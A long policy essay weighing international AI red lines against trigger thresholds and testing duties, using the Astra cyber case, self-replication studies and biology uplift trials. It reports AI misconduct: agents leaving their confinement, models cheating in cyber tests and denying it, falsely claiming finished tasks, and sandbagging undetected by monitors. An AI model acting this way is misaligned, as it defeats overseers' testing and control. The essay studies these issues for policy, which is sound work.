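On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed it by calling on states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports. He wanted the framework to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, along with support to help countries implement them.

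Most of these items are procedures. "Safeguards and standards" could include a limit on risk, but Guterres named no capability that the framework should rule out. The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A "baseline" could mean a list of duties or a maximum level of risk.

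Guterres gave more attention than the Paris signatories to countries without an AI industry. According to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), he warned of a race to the bottom on safety standards but did not want to assume a single approach for every country. He proposed comparable assessments, a common terminology, shared lessons from serious incidents and help for countries to test systems in local conditions. Local tests matter because a model's safety can vary with the user's language. allAfrica reports that models perform far worse and can be less safe in African languages and Caribbean creoles, so a company that tests mainly in English may never see the problem.

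When asked, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that a frontier developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off access to a developer's models in an emergency. She would make that power a condition of sale. The Paris signatories gave the power to cut off access to developers instead, and only recognised a need to clarify liability for cross-border harm. For a small state that buys its AI abroad, compensation and its own power to cut off access are probably worth more than another published safety framework.

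Guterres and Macron both support some prohibitions. Guterres wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and insists that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons. Macron called for bans on uses of AI that endanger children in an interview before the Paris meeting, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). These prohibitions apply to particular uses, and both men turn to procedures for the general safety of frontier models. The combination makes sense, because a government can name an intolerable use without knowing what next year's models will be able to do.

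### Agreement without a common limit

States that adopt procedures don't have to settle beforehand which capabilities are intolerable. They can also keep their different systems of regulation, which organisers of the red lines campaign give as the reason prohibitions are easier. The Paris signatories kept theirs by leaving standards and oversight to national authorities. Japan was among them, and Libnanews reports that its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

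Both camps have so far reached agreement by staying vague. The campaign does not list its red lines, and the Paris signatories did not specify what the standards would contain. But partial agreement on procedures is more useful than partial agreement on red lines. Two governments that disagree about how much help with a pathogen is too much cannot enforce a common line, but they can use the same test and exchange the results.

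The main states that host frontier AI developers may still not accept common procedures. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, took part in the Paris meeting, but his government did not sign. In September President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulating AI, according to El Cronista's *AI experts demand independent inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms*. That objection applies to shared testing rules as much as to a shared prohibition.

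### Rules for models nobody has built yet

A procedure can also outlast the technology it was written for. Whoever defines a forbidden capability has to anticipate what will be dangerous, and a limit on training compute becomes less effective as developers find more efficient methods. A duty to test each new model before release applies to whatever capabilities the model turns out to have. For this reason, the Paris signatories want evaluation tools that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities".

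In the Hugging Face incident, for example, agents left the environment in which their developer had meant to confine them. Under the Beijing scientists' red line on cyberattacks, an investigator would first have to decide whether the agents were able to cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Under a duty to report AI control incidents, the developer would have to report the escape whatever the damage, even if nobody had predicted that kind of escape.

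Procedures can become outdated too, though less visibly, because a company can keep running a test long after it has stopped measuring anything. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), one of the organisations leading the red lines campaign, relays a finding from the UK's AI Security Institute in its newsletter *Attachez vos ceintures*. Every frontier model that the institute tested in cybersecurity exercises tried to cheat, and some did not admit it when asked. Running those exercises would still satisfy a rule that required only "a cybersecurity test". A procedural floor therefore needs someone with the authority to replace its tests. The Paris signatories recognised the role of an existing network of government institutes, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in making methods and results more comparable, but they did not give anyone the authority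 to replace tests.

### Evidence for a later prohibition

Even people who want prohibitions need some of the information that procedures provide. Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the think tank CFG pointed out in *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* that other industries base their risk thresholds on scientific and experimental evidence, and that the field of AI safety is less mature. To draft a workable limit on the help models may give with pathogens, governments would want to know how much help existing models give, how much the results vary between tests, and how often safeguards fail in practice. Companies now hold much of this information, in forms that outsiders can't easily compare.

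If the repository that the Paris signatories promised held results in a standard format, a regulator could see whether one company's "high risk" corresponds to another's. Global News suggests that such comparisons would clarify the cryptic warnings that AI companies often issue about their own models. Agreed categories of incident would let governments count how often systems escape their test environments, instead of relying on the cases that reach the press.

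Supporters of red lines can accept all this and still object to gathering evidence before setting limits, because evidence takes time to gather and some harms may be irreversible. CFG itself recommended that governments set interim thresholds and revise them as knowledge improved, rather than wait. The Paris Call includes no such thresholds. Its signatories agreed to collect results but set no date or finding that would oblige them to decide on a limit, so the collecting could continue indefinitely.

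### Existing law as a base

Legislators have already written much of what a procedural minimum standard would contain. The EU AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, according to CeSIA, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, have models evaluated, order corrections and, as a last resort, impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois has legislated as well. Diplomats could start from these duties, which companies have already had to prepare for, instead of inventing new ones.

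Some people think these laws are spreading without a treaty. At a conference beside the UN General Assembly in September, Nick Moës, the head of The Future Society, said that European and Californian rules were forcing multinational companies to adapt their models globally. According to El Cronista, Jerry McNerney, a Californian state senator, argued that companies will adopt the strictest standard because training a frontier model costs so much that no company will make a separate version for each jurisdiction.

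An international floor would still be useful if McNerney is right, because his argument is only about the model. Schwab and colleagues relay the objection that companies can limit their risk documentation to the places that demand it, and this applies equally to incident reports and access for evaluators. A government that doesn't require these may get a safer model but never learn what went wrong with it. An international floor would add most in these three areas, which make up much of the Paris Call.

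A common duty to test and publish would also matter for developers that disclose little. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 as the largest open-weight model yet released, with performance close to that of the best American models. According to CeSIA, the company published no safety evaluation. The duty would have required one, but only if China had joined the standard or other governments had made compliance a condition of selling in their markets.

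### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA thought the Call lacked teeth, and also notes that it sets no shared risk limits. Before the Call existed, CeSIA had predicted in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, another issue of its newsletter, that companies and states would abandon, bypass or ignore voluntary principles. It wanted common red lines instead, with an international body to verify that states apply them.

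In its July newsletter, CeSIA made a separate complaint about the AI Act, which does have legal force. A manufacturer cannot sell a pressure cooker or a bag of cement in Europe until a third party has certified it, whereas AI developers "grade their own homework" against risk thresholds they set themselves. CeSIA contrasts this with the EU's standard for large aircraft, which requires any single failure that could bring down the aircraft to have a probability below one in a billion per hour of flight. The aviation regulator checks the manufacturer's proof, and its own pilots take part in the test flights.

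A text can therefore be ineffective because nobody enforces it or because it contains no limit to enforce. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, criticizes the Paris Call only for its lack of enforcement. He told Global News that he had nothing against its content, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Governments could meet his objection by giving regulators that role, without adding any red lines.

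In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that agreement to the Call's principles should be a condition of access to markets, according to allAfrica. This is the best reply to the charge that the Call cannot be enforced. A developer that wanted European customers would have to accept the principles even if its own government had refused to sign. But a company can agree to principles that apply "where appropriate" without committing to much. Denying market access would be a serious sanction only if a regulator decided what was appropriate.

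Supporters can add that a prohibition depends on the same procedures, because somebody has to test models, inspect companies and receive reports before anyone can know that a developer has crossed a red line. CeSIA has written that defining what is off-limits isn't enough without a system to enforce it. On 9 July it joined six other European organisations, several leading researchers and one of the AI Act's rapporteurs in urging the Commission to enforce the Act diligently. The Act includes process duties, so CeSIA evidently sees some value in them.

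The complaint about the missing limit is harder to answer. Supporters can reply that aviation regulators had long experience of how aircraft fail, and that a comparable figure for AI would currently be a guess. That is a good reason not to copy the one-in-a-billion rule, but it does little to justify letting each developer choose its own figure. Macron has accepted stricter procedures for models offered to children, telling his interviewer that companies would agree to the principle of an audit and certification before release. Extending that requirement to all frontier models would remove much of the self-assessment that CeSIA objects to, although the certifier would still need a limit to be able to refuse a certificate.

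## The case for thresholds that trigger action

A certifier can apply a limit even if governments ban nothing. Under a trigger threshold, a developer whose model reaches a named capability must respond, for example by strengthening its safeguards, waiting for approval or informing other governments. Reaching the threshold doesn't break the rule, but the developer may have to stop if it can't make the model safe.

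How much a trigger restrains anyone depends on who sets the threshold, who decides that a model has crossed it, and what must happen next. Two texts that use triggers, one by companies and one by national leaders, differ greatly on these points.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which each company promises to set its own thresholds of intolerable risk. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but nobody outside the company has to approve the thresholds. The company must explain how it chose them and give examples of situations that would cross them.

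A company may define a threshold by what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model. An outsider with access to the model can at least test for a capability, but judging the risk that remains after safeguards depends heavily on the company's opinion of its own safeguards. In both cases the company decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, although it should consider outside evaluations, again "as appropriate".

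The strictest part is a conditional prohibition. A company may continue to develop or deploy a model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If it cannot keep the risk below that level, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. But the signatories also noted that their approaches "may evolve", so a company can change a threshold it finds inconvenient, provided that it publishes its reasons.

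Under the commitments that companies signed in Seoul, a company's thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which its home government is a party. This would matter for an international minimum standard because, if the United States and China agreed on a threshold, the American and Chinese signatories would already have promised to align theirs with it.

### The Call for Control

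On 21 September 2026, the president of the European Commission and leaders from about twenty countries, not including the United States or China, issued a short appeal. The version on the Finnish president's website, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains one request to companies, one to governments and regional organisations, and one to UN members.

The leaders ask companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks. "Mandatory" is an odd word here, because a company can drop a test that only its own protocol requires. Governments could make testing a legal duty, but the leaders ask them for common standards, incident reporting and access to expertise, not for a testing law.

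Thresholds appear only in the request to UN members. The leaders ask them to consider setting up an international institution that would write standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The leaders did not specify who would set the thresholds. The institution might set them as part of its standards work, states might negotiate them, or everyone might rely on the companies' own thresholds. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, paraphrases the passage as referring to "agreed-upon thresholds", but the leaders' text contains no such agreement.

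They also did not specify who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold. The decision could fall to an institution with the power to verify it, or it could rest on the developer's word. Crossing a threshold only triggers a meeting. The developer does not have to pause while states talk, and the states do not have to decide anything.

On paper this is much weaker than the companies' promise in Seoul to stop. But unlike that promise, it gives a role to countries that don't host frontier developers. If a new model could attack a country's banks or hospitals, that country's government could question the government that hosts the developer.

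### OpenAI's threshold and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied a trigger of the Seoul type to itself in the summer of 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A group of OpenAI's own leaders assesses the evidence and makes recommendations, senior management decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

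On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests. The company restricted the model's access to networks and tools, extended its monitoring and paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls.

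On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run and a significant share of the work on Astra were still on hold. The threshold explains only part of this slowdown. OpenAI later linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra played no part.

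The company was also rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In 2025 it had expected to update the document before any model reached Critical.

**28 August.** OpenAI restarted the large training run.

On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026). In one test, Astra had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another, it built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI judged in the same announcement that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It declined to give a release date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

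On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing Astra. It initially restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, but its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had "ever broadly deployed". The company also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When researchers told it to underperform in tests and hide that it was doing so, it could avoid detection.

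Whether OpenAI kept its own rule is debatable. The framework requires a halt only until the company has "specified" adequate safeguards, and OpenAI could argue that it did so on 7 August, when it announced the new controls. A stricter reader could reply that the company was still defining its security requirements over the following weeks, while some training of Astra continued. The framework does not appoint anyone outside OpenAI to decide whether the company complied.

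### The same facts under three kinds of rule

The table applies a prohibition, a trigger and a reporting duty to these events. It includes three versions of the trigger because the result depends heavily on who makes the decision.

| Rule | Is OpenAI in breach? | What happens to the release of 3 September? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability red line at the Critical level | Yes, once Astra has the capability | It cannot go ahead, and OpenAI must remove the capability or give up the model |
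| Trigger that the developer judges, as in Seoul | No, if OpenAI concludes that its safeguards are good enough | It goes ahead |
| Trigger that a regulator judges | Only if OpenAI releases Astra without approval | It waits for the regulator |
| Trigger that convenes states, as in the Call for Control | No | It goes ahead, whatever the states discuss |
| Reporting duty | No, if the reports are complete and on time | It goes ahead, even without safeguards |

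Under the red line, the date of the breach depends on the burden of proof. If the developer has to show that its model lacks the capability, OpenAI was in breach by 7 August, when it admitted it couldn't. If an inspector has to show that the model has the capability, the evidence was probably not sufficient until 1 September. Either way, OpenAI would have learned of the breach only after committing it, because the evidence came from testing a model that already existed.

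Whether a red line covers Astra also depends on how the line is worded. Astra probably falls within the Beijing scientists' line, which covers systems able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks autonomously. But the Global Call's example would forbid only the "uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. OpenAI could argue that a release with monitoring, refusals and restricted access is controlled. On that reading, one of the red-line campaign's examples would work much like a threshold that triggers safeguards.

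Timing is the main difficulty for a trigger that convenes states. Only two days passed between the designation and the start of the release, which is hardly enough time to arrange a meeting of diplomats. If the statement of 7 August had been the trigger, they would have had almost four weeks. It would therefore be better for a treaty to start the duty when a developer can no longer rule out a capability than when the developer has confirmed it.

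A reporting duty would have given the public much of the information it received anyway, including the unwelcome finding about monitoring. OpenAI's announcements might well have satisfied such a duty.

### Permission for what should be forbidden

Advocates of red lines could fairly use the Astra case to illustrate what is wrong with triggers. OpenAI put the model in its most dangerous category and began to release it less than a month after first raising the alarm. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, had interpreted Critical in the framework's original version to mean that a developer should "not train further" and should ideally return to an earlier version of the model.

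The Critical category also soon became routine. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which also meets the Critical threshold and costs half as much to use as its predecessor. OpenAI's example of a suitable task for it is entering invoices into accounting software, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). Two more Critical models followed in November, according to the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

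Supporters of triggers can reply that a capability does not cause harm just by existing. The skill that lets a model break into a browser also lets it help the browser's maintainers find the flaw, and OpenAI began reporting the two V8 flaws to them. A ban on the capability would give up that benefit. Triggers can also lead a company to hold back a model. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. This is some evidence that a company will act on such a system, although OpenAI wrote the standards itself.

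The reply depends on how good the safeguards are, and somebody has to decide how good they must be. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve got past the model's own refusals, leaving other filters and monitors to catch it. The framework gives no figure for judging whether this is acceptable. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already complained that the company generally didn't specify the level of assurance its safeguards must provide, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

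The security firm Irregular tested Astra's cyber capabilities, and the UK's AI Security Institute examined how easily the model could evade monitoring. But the institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI still decided whether to release the model. If a regulator made that decision, as in the third row of the table, the red-line objection would be much weaker.

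Competition is another reason not to leave the trigger to companies. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the rival. An international minimum standard that imposed the same trigger on both companies would remove most of the excuse for lowering safeguards in this way.

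Some capabilities may still call for a prohibition. OpenAI can cut off a customer who misuses Astra, or withdraw the model, but nobody can reliably withdraw a model that has copied itself to computers around the world. Someone who steals a model gets its abilities without the developer's filters. A threshold that triggers safeguards makes sense only if those safeguards can work and someone can still act when they fail.

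### The dispute over definitions

Supporters of purely procedural rules can object that an international threshold, like a red line, needs a definition of the dangerous capability. Negotiators would then have to argue over that definition, which common testing and reporting rules were meant to avoid.

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 nations at the Seoul summit had agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including help with biological and chemical weapons. The Paris Call, two and a half years later, sets no common limit. Negotiators would also have much to dispute in OpenAI's definition of Critical, since it does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a "hardened" one must be.

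OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that it was "difficult" to set a threshold for three of the four biology tests it now uses at the Critical level. It settled on provisional figures, partly after a survey of 14 outside experts. Two rival governments, each with an industry to protect, are unlikely to find setting thresholds any easier.

The best reply is that a trigger can work with a rougher definition than a ban can, because a mistake does less harm. A false alarm under a ban could force a developer to give up a harmless model, whereas under a trigger it leads to extra safeguards and some delay. OpenAI was able to act on 7 August without knowing whether Astra was Critical. It likewise treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution. The model had exceeded the threshold on three of four tests, but two of those three may have become too easy to be informative.

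Delay is costly, however. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security measures, and estimated that monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers. The more a trigger requires, the harder developers and their governments will fight over its wording. A vague threshold is probably workable only when crossing it leads to something as mild as a meeting, rather than a halt to development.

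States could therefore begin with notification and use the thresholds that companies already have. Whenever a developer could not rule out that a model had reached the developer's own highest threshold, its government would have to tell the others. States would not need a common definition at the start. But this would reward a company for setting its highest threshold too high for its models to reach, so governments would eventually need a shared minimum. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments have promised to align their thresholds with such a minimum if their home governments agree to it.

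## Whether a prohibited capability can be defined and measured

Any limit that states share needs a test that rival governments would accept. The test matters more for a ban than for a trigger, because under a ban the result decides whether a model may exist. Researchers have studied two proposed red lines, autonomous replication and help with biological weapons, closely enough to show how such a test might work.

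### Has a model already copied itself?

In December 2024, four researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two models had crossed the red line on self-replication (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, both of which anyone can download. The researchers counted a trial as a success if the running system, without human help, created a separate copy that worked in the same way and stayed running. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of self-replication risk for their own, stronger models.

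The set-up made replication easier. The researchers told each system to replicate itself on the local device, started it in the folder that held its own files, and let it run commands freely on a computer with room for two copies. It therefore didn't have to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from a protected server, find or pay for another computer, or hide from anybody. In some earlier runs the copy did reach a second machine, but the researchers had supplied and connected that machine. They chose downloadable models because a copy of a system that relies on a company's server stops working when the company switches the server off.

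Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a thread also titled *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), replied that the systems had only copied some files and run a script. One pointed out that computer viruses have long copied themselves. Another wrote that an AI could spread like a virus only if it could get new computing power, by earning money or by hacking. The comments are brief, and at least one commenter had only skimmed the paper, but the point about computing power is good.

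The two sides agreed on what had happened but disagreed about what counts as replication. The Beijing scientists' wording, which forbids systems that can copy themselves without human approval and assistance, doesn't settle the matter. The Fudan researchers approved the copying when they ordered it, but it's unclear whether the files and the spare computing power count as assistance.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead split replication into four skills in *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations: obtaining the model's weights, getting money or computing power, installing a copy on new computers, and keeping it running out of human reach. In the first round, the best of seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, but on only nine in their hardest versions. Every model failed the identity checks that financial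 companies use.

Scores then rose quickly. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these evaluations, and by the summer of 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent. AISI still considered replication unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The tasks are simplified, models struggled most with the later stages, and a real attempt would have to succeed at a series of steps without being detected. A system with a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time, or more often if it could retry.

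According to AISI, a model that fails RepliBench's component tasks probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all may still fail to put them together. RepliBench can therefore help to clear a model, but it can't prove a breach. In an end-to-end test, by contrast, a working copy proves that replication is possible, at least under the conditions of the test. The Fudan group's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), presents the end-to-end approach as its main advance over earlier work.

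*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies on how well they measured dangerous properties. It gave the follow-up and RepliBench the same marks for quality, but the two had opposite results, so it rated the evidence on replication as "speculative".

### Three meanings of replication

Later experiments came closer to real conditions. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that in May 2026 Palisade Research had AI agents break into deliberately vulnerable computers, start a working copy of themselves there and continue from the new machine. Within a year, the rate of complete success had risen from 6 to 81 per cent with Anthropic's models and from 0 to 33 per cent with OpenAI's. As in the earlier experiments, the researchers had told the agents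 to replicate. Outside experts doubted that the largest models could spread this way, because moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored network would probably attract attention.

In October, Anthropic warned that much smaller models might manage it. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already do many of the separate tasks but struggled to complete the whole process reliably, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Anthropic thought these models could gain the necessary capabilities by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, detected "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration".

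Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who studies networks of hijacked devices, told Engadget in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that "self-replicating" was somewhat of a misnomer, because Anthropic's experiment involved splitting the model into pieces. Under a treaty, an inspector would have to decide whether a model running in pieces on twenty devices counts as one copy, twenty or none.

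A drafter could choose among at least three meanings:

| What the clause counts as replication | Closest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a second copy on a computer the system already uses | Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Success in five and nine of ten trials |
| Breaking into weakly defended test computers and starting a copy there | Palisade Research, 2026 | Success in up to 81 per cent of attempts |
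| Getting computing power on the open internet and keeping copies running while people try to remove them | AISI's component tests, to 2025 | High scores on some early steps, with success in real conditions judged unlikely |

A clause using the definition in the top row would outlaw models that people could download in 2024. The definition in the bottom row describes the actual danger, but nobody can test for it fully without releasing a replicating system onto the internet. Uuk and colleagues describe this as a possible limit on the evidence, because responsible researchers may never be able to run a realistic test for the most dangerous properties.

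That leaves something like the middle row, where the details of the test network become part of the law. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report, uses a definition of this type, under which a system has to copy its weights, its code and the software it runs on to other machines or clusters without human supervision. The Fudan group's main trials would not count because they took place on a single computer.

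### How much help is too much?

A clause on weapons needs a numerical threshold as well as a definition, and the best evidence for setting that threshold is a laboratory trial from the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

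Only four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 per cent succeeding compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and generally got further on tasks they didn't finish. Because so few people completed the core tasks, the researchers afterwards pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

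Suppose a red line defined "substantial" uplift as a doubling of the success rate on a typical task. The interval includes both no effect and a doubling. If the developer has to show that its model is below the line, it fails, because the true figure could be as high as 2.62. If the regulator has to show that the model is above the line, it fails too, because the best estimate is well below 2. Whether the model is banned or cleared on the same trial results would therefore depend on who bears the burden of proof, which the Beijing scientists put on the developer.

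A larger trial would narrow the range. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks, because far fewer people succeeded than they had expected. By standard formulas, a trial would need roughly 250 to 320 people in each group, three to four times as many as theirs had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. A regulator would need a trial of that size for every model or group of models it wanted to check.

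The clause would also have to specify what must double. A gain of 1.4 times on each of three independent tasks would multiply to about 2.7 times for all three, so the combined gain would be above the threshold even though each task was below it. Real tasks are not independent, and the gain for the core sequence in the researchers' model was only 1.32 times. But a developer and a regulator could each pick the measure that suited them unless the treaty specified one.

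### The same models pass one test and fail another

Computer-based tests have produced very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87), with accuracy rising from about 5 to over 17 per cent. When AISI asked non-experts to write a plan for recovering a virus, their odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high with AI. Both results are well above a red line set at a doubling.

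The difference is partly due to the practical skills that laboratory work requires. Participants in the trial had to handle cells without contaminating them and judge by eye whether they were healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Models also often gave wrong answers when participants needed specific DNA sequences, and a novice may not notice such a mistake until an experiment has failed. Other results conflict for less obvious reasons. In AISI's internal laboratory studies, novices who used the model more were more likely to succeed, whereas Hong and colleagues found no such relationship.

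Laboratory trials measure something closer to the harm than computer tests do, but they are slow. Participants in the 2025 trial got access to GPT-5 on the 28th day and to Claude Opus 4.1 on the 35th, and the results appeared the following February. Hong and colleagues warn against treating those results as an estimate of the worst case, since newer models and better tools could help novices more. It would be sensible to screen models with computer tests and run occasional laboratory trials to learn what the scores mean, because a ban based on computer tests alone would catch some models that give little practical help.

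Anthropic reached firmer conclusions about later models. In 2026 it judged that its models had reached its threshold for known chemical or biological weapons but not its threshold for novel ones. In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These conclusions are compatible with the trial, which tested older models with novices. A red line at Anthropic's threshold for known weapons would have forbidden models it had already built, while a red line at its threshold for novel weapons would have allowed them.

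The choice of test subjects matters as much. The Beijing scientists' red line on weapons refers to "actors", which includes trained teams with money, and a test on 153 beginners can't show how much a model helps such a team. A threshold for novel weapons is even harder to test, because no responsible researcher would ask experts to build a new weapon to see whether the model helped.

### Models that recognise a test

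A capability test works only if the model performs as well as it can. In the RepliBench trials, some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, and others claimed to have finished a task without doing anything. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. AISI found that models could sandbag when told to, including open-weight models several generations behind the frontier. By late 2025, it had not found one doing so uninstructed. Uuk and colleagues also judged the evidence for situational awareness, a model's ability to understand its own circumstances, to be weakly negative overall. However, their review covers models only up to mid-2025, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra could underperform on request without detection.

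One reply is to look for signs of sandbagging. AISI tried monitors that read a model's answers and written reasoning, and probes that look for patterns in its internal activity. The probes worked well on small models. On a larger model doing a more complex task, both methods became less accurate, possibly because they could not always distinguish deliberate failure from an honest mistake. An inspector who relied on them would sometimes accuse a developer of sandbagging when its model was just bad at the task.

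A model can hide a skill more easily than it can fake one. If the tester checks the result and not the model's claim, a working copy of the model on another computer is good evidence that it breached a ban on self-replication, even if the model knew it was being tested. A failed attempt, however, is weak evidence of compliance. This is most problematic for rules that require developers to prove their models safe, because much of the evidence they can offer consists of failed attempts.

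### Abilities that appear after release

People often find ways to improve a model's performance once it is in use. Much of the gain comes from scaffolding, software that gives a model tools and helps it plan. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolding raised average success on a software-engineering benchmark by almost 40 per cent over a basic set-up. AISI later spent two weeks improving one model's tools and instructions, and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The Fudan researchers had also improved the scaffolding, which may partly explain why they saw replication in weaker models than those OpenAI and Google had tested.

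A developer could therefore comply on the day of release and be in breach six months later without having changed the model. States could set the limit below the level that worries them, to leave room for later gains in capability. They could also require repeated tests, such as the periodic third-party "health checks" that participants called for in the London session recorded by The Future Society. Repeated testing is a reasonable answer for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, since the developer can still restrict or withdraw it.

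The treaty could count a model as having a prohibited capability only if testers found it with the best methods known at the time. Developers would then know what standard to meet, but the treaty would have to make clear that a certificate shows only that nobody had found the capability by that date.

### Skills that defenders want

Growing cells and assembling DNA, two of the tasks in the biology trial, are ordinary work in medical research. AISI found that the best models scored almost 90 per cent higher than human experts at troubleshooting experiments. Such help is as useful to a vaccine researcher as to an attacker. Replication can also be harmless. In one scenario in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an agent has to spread demand across computers, and starting another copy of a model can be a normal part of that job.

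Supporters of capability red lines can answer that a ban should cover only the narrow skill that matters for a weapon. There is some early evidence that developers can prevent a model from learning such a skill, while keeping its useful ones, by removing certain harmful material from the training data. AISI considers it unclear how precise or effective this technique is in practice. The technique seems less promising for cyber skills, because finding a flaw is the same task for an attacker and a defender.

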